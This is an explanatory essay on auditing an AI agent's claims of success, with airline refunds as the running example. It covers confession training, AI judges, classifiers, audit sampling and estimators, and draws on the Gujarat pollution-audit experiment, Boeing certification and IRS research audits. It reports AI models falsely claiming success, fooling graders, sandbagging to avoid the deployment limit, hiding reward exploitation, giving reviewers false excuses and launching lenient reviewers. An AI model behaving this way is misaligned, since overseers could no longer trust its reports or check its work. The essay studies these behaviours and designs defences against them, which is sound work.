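2. A system message then asks for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.
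4. That score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps whatever the cheating earned and gains a further reward for admitting it.

The last step resembles the leniency that some regulators offer to firms that report their own violations, except that the model also keeps its gains. The step is included because penalising confessions would give the model an incentive to hide its behaviour in them too. A developer who later used confessions to punish bad answers would recreate that incentive.

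OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of all cases, including those without misbehaviour, so this figure isn't a false-success rate. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its misbehaviour.

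A model that can fool the grader of its answers could presumably also fool the grader of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this, but argue that the model would usually have no reason to, because honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Faking the solution then earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead admit it and point to the line of code that does the faking, so the grader only has to check that line. If the grader accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

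The argument doesn't require a particularly good grader, but it fails wherever a grader would accept a false claim of compliance more readily than a true admission. This might happen if a model falsely writes "I read all 400 complaints" in its confession and the grader has no log to compare it with.

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures during training. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it had missed the word counts. Once the model confessed that the counts were wrong, even a poor judge could usually confirm it.

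Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, whereas before it had often said only that it wasn't sure. This change could reflect more careful checking as much as greater honesty. The original model already confessed fairly well, so these tests put little pressure on it to lie.

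Confessions got worse on one evaluation, which tested *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model learned that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. After training, it more often failed to confess fully. In most of these cases it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. That admission is usually enough for an airline deciding whether to accept one piece of work, but a developer trying to work out why the model fails also needs to know the motive.

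Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, ran a harder test of concealment. They started with a Llama 3.3 model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks in its reward and never admit it. When asked about its own responses, the model did not admit to any exploitation. Dietz's team then trained a small set of additional weights to make the model review its responses honestly, and switched them on only after it had responded. With these weights on, the model flagged 96.6 percent of the responses that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3 percent of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model reading the same responses flagged only 46.1 percent, so the model with the added weights was probably using knowledge that the text alone did not reveal.

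Half of the responses in that test were bad. If only one in ten were bad, then out of 1,000 responses the review would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 42, so roughly three flags in ten would be false alarms. The flags would still be a good way to choose which responses to check first.

The airline can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can copy the format. After the agent reports on a refund, the airline can ask it in a separate request to list each requirement, state whether it met that requirement and cite the evidence. Greenblatt found that models often admit gaps when asked directly, so this may well help. The airline should measure the effect on claims it has already audited, because OpenAI's results come from a model trained to confess. It should also choose the questions carefully, because Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly and still leave out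 problems nobody thought to ask about.

### Mistakes the agent doesn't know it has made

OpenAI found that when its trained model failed to confess, the cause was almost always sincere confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. A model that wrongly believes it followed an instruction will report that it did in both its answer and its confession, and rewarding honesty gives it no reason to report otherwise.

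Some of these mistakes are visible to the agent. In one household task that Yang, Wang and colleagues ran, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread. The agent saw its empty hand and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although the bread lay in view on the floor. A second look or a search for faults might have caught the error.

Other mistakes trigger no error that the agent could notice. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software for managing orders and stock. The software rejected badly formed requests, so the agent could correct those, but it accepted well-formed requests that broke company policy. In one case the agent decided, with no evidence, that damaged circuit boards belonged in the fridge, and the software returned no error. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong.

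The airline has the same difficulty with refunds that a bank rejects an hour after the agent has finished. Suppose this happens to 3 percent of refunds, with no warning sign at the time. An honest, calibrated agent would report a 97 percent chance of success for every refund. The airline can use that estimate to decide whether to check. If each rejection loses it $200, the expected loss is $6 per refund, so a $5 check is worthwhile. But the agent can only know the 3 percent rate if someone has followed up on earlier refunds and given it the results. It also can't tell which 30 of 1,000 refunds will be rejected, so the airline has to find that out from the bank.

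## Choosing who checks the claims

A bank can confirm whether a refund went through, but many claims need a checker who can use judgement, such as an employee, an outside firm or a second AI model. A skilled checker is of little use if the checker is rewarded more for passing claims than for rejecting them. The clearest evidence comes from factory auditors in western India.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

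Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney emissions, and sends a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

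Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

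Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file these audits. In the control group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

1. A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
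3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Everyone knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

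Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56 percent of the repeat readings were, so auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. Weekly variation in pollution would not explain the gap, because it would produce errors in both directions. The auditors' figures also bunched just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

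If the auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they falsely reported about 65 percent of violations as compliant, and about 34 percent of their reports of compliance were false. The first figure corresponds to an agent's false-success rate and the second to its claim error rate.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. By the same calculation, the claim error rate fell from 34 to about 8 percent. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for severe violations. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new arrangement still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, whereas 14 percent of the repeat readings fell there.

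In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when a plant could not choose or pay it, so more honest auditors don't explain the improvement. An overseer comparing AI checkers should therefore think as much about the arrangement a checker will work under as about which one to buy.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay but no repeat readings, an auditor could keep the money and still take a bribe. Repeat readings would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Accuracy pay began a year after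 the other changes, which provides some evidence that it helped separately, but it wasn't randomly assigned. An overseer who copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect an 80 percent reduction.

### Employees who certify their own company's aircraft

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for separate firms, but in American aviation a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, lets approved companies certify parts of their own aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees do this work. They are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

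The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing for an aircraft that crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the 1,500 Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

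Gujarat's auditors invented readings, whereas the main problem at Boeing was that people did not report what they knew. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. Another representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided that the software violated no requirement, and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about it.

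Repeating a random fifth of the representatives' tests might not have uncovered these problems, because the tests could have been accurate. The FAA needed to hear about dangers that its rules had not anticipated, but an earlier reorganisation had made that less likely. Company engineers who certified work for the FAA used to deal directly with a contact there, and after the change they went through Boeing's managers. An international review also found that the FAA's engineers may have been too little involved to judge the plane's compliance. An overseer who delegates nearly all the checking can lose the knowledge needed to judge whether it is done well.

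The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reached a similar conclusion about independence in 2021. It found that Boeing's structure did not ensure the representatives were independent enough, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations. The two still listed as open concern new technology in old aircraft models and the work of the FAA group that evaluates pilot training.

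US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers often did more than 90 percent of the certification work. This is weak evidence that the delegation system was safe, because most of the aircraft types flying in those years had received approval before the system was fully in place in 2009.

The FAA has since tested whether Boeing can resume one delegated job, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs. The FAA had taken over this job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority in 2022 for three years instead of the standard five, to require improvements. In May 2025 it renewed that authority for another three years. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again certify some of the planes, alternating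 weeks with the FAA. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported similar findings on production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. It returned the job to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 planes from July 20, 2026, and said that its inspectors would spend more time on earlier stages of production.

An overseer can test an AI checker against staff by dividing claims between them and comparing what each finds. Assigning each claim at random would be better than following a known schedule, which people can prepare for, as some cities did with air-quality monitoring. Similar findings are reassuring only if at least one of the checkers is good at finding faults.

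The FAA's trial is little evidence of whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous design, because it covered the last step in building each plane, and the fault in MCAS was in the design. Similarly, an AI checker's success on routine refunds doesn't show that it can approve a database migration.

### AI models as judges

The cheapest checker is often another language model, which reads the agent's transcript and decides whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 of the customer-service conversations. Each judge worked under five conditions: reading the whole conversation, reading it without the agent's closing message, working through a checklist, seeing only the customer's requests and the agent's tool outputs, and assessing the conversation turn by turn.

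The highest AUROC any combination of judge and prompt scored at telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. When Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's own statement of what the task required, which the agent had not seen, Sonnet scored 0.63. Newer models than these five are now available, so an overseer should test one before ruling out AI judges.

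Advani attributes this to judges treating confident language as evidence of success. Three of the judges rated conversations with confident closing messages as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. The closing message also can't be the whole problem, because removing it helped four of the five judges, but never by more than 0.08.

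Two other difficulties probably contributed. The judge did not see the final state of the database under any of these conditions, so it had to infer the outcome from the conversation. Judges also seem to take activity as a sign of success. In the personal-app tasks, where agents wrote no closing message, Advani found that judges were more convinced by long and complex series of commands, even when the agent had only read data.

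Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained text classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a conversation, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in the training data, and 0.95 on the personal-app tasks, where the input was the agent's sequence of commands. A classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per conversation, while a judge takes about four seconds.

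When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of customer-service conversations, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. Advani contrasts this with 13 percent for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair because false successes were much more common in the judge's sample. Based on the published figures, they made up about 45 percent of that sample and about 7 percent of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its sample would have caught only about 22 percent of the false successes. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, 0.83 to 0.64, and this measure does not depend on how common false successes are.

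The classifiers depend heavily on the vocabulary of the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. The classifiers transferred better to model families missing from the training data, with an average AUROC of 0.91, although they had seen other models attempt the same tasks.

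A classifier also recognises conversations that resemble earlier false claims without verifying the claims themselves, so a change of style can change its verdict. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident reports of completion, the verdicts of both classifiers and judges changed in 20 to 25 percent of cases. An agent rewarded in training for passing the classifier would probably learn to write that way by itself. The airline can use a classifier to decide which claims staff should check first, but it will need to audit claims against the payments database to get the labelled examples.

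### Keeping the agent from influencing its checker

Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay describes agents persuading AI reviewers that do more than read a transcript. When he told a separate copy of the model to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups, it usually gave him a reasonable picture of straightforward work. On harder work, a write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions described the exact kind of cheating involved.

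When a reviewer noticed a gap, the agent would often call it future work or a documented limitation, or falsely claim to be short of time, and the reviewer often accepted the excuse. Reviewers' ratings could poorly reflect real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. Greenblatt gives no counts for these observations, but they fit Advani's finding that judges reward the appearance of success.

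Greenblatt also noticed that agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much more lenient. Gujarat's factories had the same advantage by picking their own auditors. The airline's own software should therefore start the checker and send it a fixed prompt that the agent cannot edit. The prompt should list the kinds of false claim that earlier audits found, because in Greenblatt's experience reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless he told them to look for it and described the type.

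An agent that can't choose its checker may still be able to try again until it passes. Suppose the checker misses 20 percent of false claims and judges each submission independently. An agent that can submit the same false claim up to three times then has a 49 percent chance of getting it through (1 − 0.8³). The airline can prevent this by refusing to recheck unchanged work and sending a claim to staff after a second rejection.

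A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may misread an error message in the same way the agent did. A model from another developer should share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but perhaps not many fewer, since the models from three developers that Kaddour and colleagues tested were usually wrong on the same cases. The airline should compare candidate checkers on false claims its own agent has made, because a good score on a general benchmark doesn't show that a checker catches those.

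To keep the agent's prose from swaying the checker, the airline can reduce the report to its bare claims, such as "refund of $686 to the customer's card". The checker should get these along with the original request, look up the records itself, and have a large enough budget to do so. Gujarat's plants paid too little for proper measurements, and an AI checker whose budget covers only a tenth of the files has to guess about the rest. The Boeing case suggests also asking the checker an open question, such as whether it saw anything the airline would want to know about, even if it broke no rule.

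Finally, staff should recheck a random sample of the checker's verdicts, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings. Neither the vendor that sold the agent nor a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds should do this rechecking, because both gain from a lenient checker. A similar conflict of interest can arise when an AI company pays its outside auditor. If the airline uses the results to train or replace its checker, it should reward correct verdicts, because a checker rewarded only for finding false claims would learn to flag everything.

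### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Every checker makes mistakes, so the share of claims it flags can differ from the share that are false. *Sensitivity*, or the detection probability, is the share of false claims that the checker flags. *Specificity* is the share of true claims that it passes.

The flags consist of the false claims that the checker catches and the true claims that it wrongly rejects. If *t* is the true share of false claims, then

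flagged rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the claim error rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose an AI checker flags 12 percent of the airline's refund claims, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. This is slightly better than Advani's classifier, which has values of about 0.72 and 0.95, calculated from its results at a 10 percent flag rate. The true rate of false claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, about 93 are false. The checker flags 75 of those and 45 of the true claims, for a total of 120.

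Of the 880 claims that the checker passes, about 19 are false, or 2.1 percent. That is below the 2.5 percent threshold for a $5 staff check and a $200 loss, so the airline can accept the passed claims and have staff check only the 120 flagged ones. Those checks cost $600 and the missed false claims lose about $3,730, for a total of about $4,330. Checking all 1,000 claims would cost $5,000, so the saving is a modest $670 or so before the cost of the AI checker.

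The corrected rate depends on accurate figures for the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and specificity matters most when false claims are rare. If the checker's real specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 12 percent flag rate would imply a false-claim rate of only 2.9 percent. At 0.88, false alarms alone would account for every flag. An error in sensitivity matters less here, since a sensitivity of 0.60 would raise the estimate only to 12.7 percent. A corrected rate below zero means that one of the inputs is wrong or that the sample was too small.

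The correction is useless for a checker that is close to guessing. It flags true and false claims about equally often, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, and the formula divides by that sum minus 1, which is close to zero. If they add up to 1.1 and the estimate is 9.3 percent, increasing the specificity by one percentage point raises the estimate to about 17.5 percent. Many of Advani's judges were close to guessing.

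To measure both figures, staff have to recheck some of the claims the checker passed as well as some it flagged. Rechecking only the flagged claims shows how many are false alarms, but not how many false claims the checker missed. The rechecked claims should come from the airline's current work, because a checker's accuracy on retail returns or on last year's agent may differ from its accuracy on today's refunds. Planting known false claims is a quicker way to estimate sensitivity, but the estimate will be too high if the planted claims are easier to spot than the agent's own.

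## How many claims to audit to learn the error rate

To apply the acceptance rule or correct for a checker's mistakes, the airline needs a set of claims whose true outcomes its staff have established. It must decide how many claims to audit and how to choose them. This section covers auditing only to measure how often claims are false. Auditing often enough to discourage false claims is a separate problem.

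### Random and targeted audits

The US tax agency, the IRS, runs separate audits for measurement and for enforcement. Its ordinary audits aim to recover money from returns that look wrong. Its National Research Program audits randomly chosen returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Actions Are Needed to Improve the Completeness, Development, and Review* (2023), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), explains that the random audits give a statistically valid picture of taxpayers. Results from the ordinary audits don't apply to the general population without further assumptions and modelling.

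The airline would have the same problem if it audited only claims that looked suspicious. About half of the conversations that Advani's text classifier flagged were false successes, compared with about 7 percent of all conversations. If the airline used the figure for flagged conversations as its overall rate, it would overestimate the rate about sevenfold.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off with real tax data. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Choosing the returns that a model expected to owe the most recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for choosing at random. But the model's estimates of average misreporting, learned from those targeted audits, were off by 16 percent on average.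 Reserving about a tenth of the audits for random returns cut this bias to 6 percent and recovered only $2.3 million less.

The estimates from random audits had almost no bias, but they varied more between simulations (a standard deviation of 15 percent, compared with 9 percent for targeted audits). More random audits would reduce that variation, but more audits of suspicious returns would not necessarily remove the bias in the targeted estimates.

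Targeted audits can also produce an unbiased estimate of the error rate if every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and the airline audits a random half of the flagged claims and a random twentieth of the others. To estimate the total number of false claims, the airline counts each false claim it finds among the flagged ones as two and each one it finds among the others as 20.

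| Group | Claims | Audited | Found false | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 10 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 950 | 260 | 700 |

Weighting the audited claims by their chances of selection gives an estimated error rate of 7 percent, although 27 percent of the audited claims were false. This method fails if nobody knows those chances. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019), a study of Italian sales tax, had to use audits that the revenue agency had chosen by undisclosed criteria, and warns that such a sample can invalidate conclusions about taxpayers in general.

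### Weak points in the tax estimates

Even a random sample can raise suspicion if nobody can verify how officials drew it. The IRS assigns each return a random number and selects the return if that number is low enough. A starting value, called a seed, determines all the numbers, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. In 2022, after a news outlet questioned whether the IRS had chosen certain taxpayers at random, a contractor reran the selection with the original seeds and got the same returns. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) concluded that the original draw was random.

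However, staff shortages had led the IRS to cut each year's sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000, and officials had not recorded the seeds for this second draw in advance. Someone could therefore have tried different seeds until one kept a particular taxpayer in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct but could not dismiss the risk. The airline can avoid such doubts by waiting until the agent's reports are final, generating a seed in front of someone outside the team, and writing it down before drawing the sample.

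According to the same report, the selection program for tax year 2019 did not recognise a new form for older taxpayers, so the IRS had to pick about 770 of those returns separately. An airline that introduces a new type of refund could similarly leave it out of the sample. Staff should therefore compare the number of claims in the sampling list with the number of refunds in the agent's work queue.

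The estimates also take years to produce. The IRS published its figures for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). Its later figures are projections that assume taxpayer behaviour has not changed, and in September 2026 GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still treated 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed. The annual sample has shrunk from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to about 4,000, and the IRS publishes no margins of error for the tax gap.

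Examiners also miss some errors, and a larger sample would not fix this. The IRS adjusts its total by estimating what its best examiners would have found, which raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Officials told GAO that they don't know whether the adjusted figure is too high or too low. The airline's measured error rate will also be too low if its staff miss some of the false claims they audit, unless it corrects for this as it would for a faulty AI checker.

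Delay would hurt the airline more than it hurts the IRS. At 20 audits a week, 300 audits take 15 weeks and 860 take 43, and the developer may replace the model before the audits are finished. Doing many audits soon after each update is better than spreading them evenly over the year.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose the airline audits 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no false ones. If 1 percent of all claims were false, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At any higher error rate, it would be even less likely. The airline can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the claims are false. In general, if *n* audits find no false claims, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

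A small audit can find no errors even when the error rate is above zero. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, uses AI judges to check whether agents followed instructions. Reviewers examined 100 of these checks, taken from randomly chosen attempts, and found no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the judges could still be wrong up to 3 percent of the time.

The airline needs more audits if it finds some false claims. If checking a claim costs $5 and accepting a false one loses $200, the acceptance threshold is an error rate of 2.5 percent.

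| False claims found | Audits needed to support "at most 1 percent" | Audits needed to support "at most 2.5 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 119 |
| 1 | 473 | 188 |
| 2 | 628 | 250 |
| 3 | 773 | 308 |

The airline has to choose a row before it starts. If it planned 119 audits, found one false claim and then continued to 188, it would have given the agent two chances to pass, and the 95 percent confidence would no longer hold. Good agents also often fail with the smallest sample. An agent with a claim error rate of 1 percent has only about a 30 percent chance of completing 119 audits without a false claim. If the airline plans 308 audits and tolerates up to three false claims, the same agent passes about 63 percent of the time.

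An airline that wants to estimate the rate itself, rather than show that it is below a limit, can use a standard formula. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, at 95 percent confidence,

audits needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating a rate of about 10 percent to within 2 points takes about 860 audits. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many. The total number of claims hardly matters unless it is small. The airline would need about 800 audits for 10,000 claims and about 860 for a million.

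Often the airline can decide with far fewer audits. If it finds ten false claims in 100 audits, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. That range is wide, but all of it lies above the 2.5 percent threshold, so the airline should check these claims.

### Dividing the sample by task type

Suppose that 9,000 of the airline's 10,000 claims are about routine refunds and 1,000 are about bookings shared with other airlines. If 2 percent of the routine claims and 30 percent of the shared-booking claims are false, the overall rate is 4.8 percent. If the airline applied the 2.5 percent threshold to the overall rate, it would check every claim, including routine ones that it should accept.

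A stratified sample, like the one in the Danish tax experiment, avoids this by drawing from each group separately. The IRS divided individual returns for tax year 2017 into 88 groups. It originally planned to audit one return in 58,692 in the group with the lowest sampling rate and one in 138 in the group with the highest.

A simple random sample of 400 claims would include only about 40 from shared bookings. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the number of audits in each group should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's expected error rate. In this example, that means auditing 293 routine claims and 107 from shared bookings, which reduces the margin of error on the overall rate from 2.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

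If the airline plans a separate rule for each group, it should consider how close each group's error rate is to the threshold. Nine false claims in 30 audits would show that it should check shared bookings. The routine rate of 2 percent is so close to the 2.5 percent threshold that telling them apart could take about 3,000 audits. But the airline can accept that uncertainty, because the wrong choice would cost only about $1 per claim, the difference between a $5 check and a $4 expected loss.

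*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) instead groups a model's answers by its stated confidence to test whether this reduces the number that people have to check. Such grouping helps only if the confident claims are false less often than the less confident ones.

The sample should also include some tasks that the agent reported as failures. In another part of *MultiVerse*'s human audit, the AI judges had scored six unsuccessful attempts as successes and two successful attempts as failures. The errors partly cancelled out, so the judges overstated the success rate by about 2 percentage points. Reviewers who checked only reported successes would have missed the two false failures and overstated the judges' net error by half. A false report of failure can also be expensive. If the agent wrongly reports that a refund failed, staff may pay the customer twice.

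### Using the claims that nobody audited

The airline can make its estimate more precise by using the agent's reports on all tasks, even if it doesn't trust them. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, then

estimated success rate = share claimed over all tasks + average of (true − claimed) in the random sample

Suppose the agent reports success on 92 percent of 10,000 tasks. Staff audit 400 tasks, chosen at random from all 10,000, and find 44 false claims of success and no successes reported as failures. Each false claim counts as −1 and each accurate report as 0, so the average correction is −44/400, or −11 percentage points. The estimated success rate is 92 − 11 = 81 percent.

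The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 400), or about 3.1 points. If the airline ignored the unaudited reports, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 400), or about 3.8 points, and it would need about 630 audits to reduce that to 3.1. The reports reduce the margin because they give the airline an exact count of the failures the agent admitted, so it has to estimate only the unadmitted failures from the sample.

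The estimate is right on average even if the agent exaggerates. If the agent had reported another 600 of its failures as successes, the claimed share of successes would have been 6 points higher, but the correction from a random sample would also have been 6 points larger on average. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) explains that this works for biased predictions in general because the expected prediction, plus the expected difference when the prediction is subtracted from the truth, equals the expected truth.

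If the agent always claims success, its reports add no information to the audits. The claimed success rate is 100 percent, and the correction subtracts the failure rate in the audited sample, which leaves the success rate from the audits alone. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes one such agent, which accepted all of its own work even when the finished work plainly showed whether it met the specification.

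The reports can't make the estimate of the claim error rate more precise, because that rate covers only tasks the agent reported as successes. In the example, the agent claimed success on about 368 of the 400 audited tasks, and 44 of those claims were false. The estimated claim error rate is therefore 12 percent, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, whether or not the airline uses the unaudited claims.

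To do better, the airline needs a signal that differs from claim to claim, such as an AI checker's verdict. If 9.3 percent of claims are false, auditing 400 random claims gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Adding verdicts on all the claims from the checker described earlier, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, reduces the margin to 2.5 points. The airline doesn't need to know the checker's sensitivity or specificity in advance, because the random audits measure its errors directly.

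A poor checker can make the estimate worse, though. One that flagged half of all claims at random would double the margin to 5.7 points. An auditor can prevent this by multiplying the verdicts by a suitable weight, usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the formula. A weight near 0 suits a useless checker, since it nearly removes the verdicts from the estimate. A weight of about 0.6 suits the good checker and cuts its margin to 2.1 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed weight, and that the best weight makes it at least as precise as the audits alone. That paper applies the method to AI evaluation, where automatic scores supplement a small number of human ratings.

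Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1970s under the name *difference estimation*. Machine-learning researchers usually call it *prediction-powered inference*, the name Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues gave to a broader set of techniques in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas for an average are identical and traces the older one to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976; Angelopoulos and colleagues had also noted the connection. Overseers can plan a sample for this method with the free software that comes with *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

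Mozer warns against applying one correction to two groups when the predictions are more biased for one of them. Suppose the airline's old agent claims 90 percent success and achieves 85, while its new agent claims 95 and achieves 80. If the airline audits both equally and pools the results, it will subtract 10 points from each and conclude that the new agent is better, with 85 percent success to the old agent's 80. More audits won't fix this, so each agent needs its own correction. The airline must also train its checker on different audited claims from the ones it uses to correct it, because the checker will look more accurate on the claims it was trained on than it really is.

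Overseers need to audit at least some claims to learn the error rate. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that no method can reliably estimate a model's calibration error from the model's own signals without some true outcomes. A well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can give the same answers with the same confidence, so only the outcomes distinguish them.

### What election audits add

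Sometimes the airline doesn't need to know the error rate, only whether a batch of claims is reliable enough to accept. Election officials face a similar problem after machines count the ballots and report a winner. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark developed in the late 2000s, officials test the reported result against a random sample of paper ballots. They set a risk limit, such as 5 percent, the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner. Then they draw ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. Colorado began auditing its elections this way statewide in 2017.

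One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported result is 55 percent for the winner and 45 percent for the loser. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The audit stops when the score reaches 20. If the race were actually a tie, each ballot would leave the score unchanged on average, so the score would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported result is correct, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average, whether the election is in a small county or a large state.

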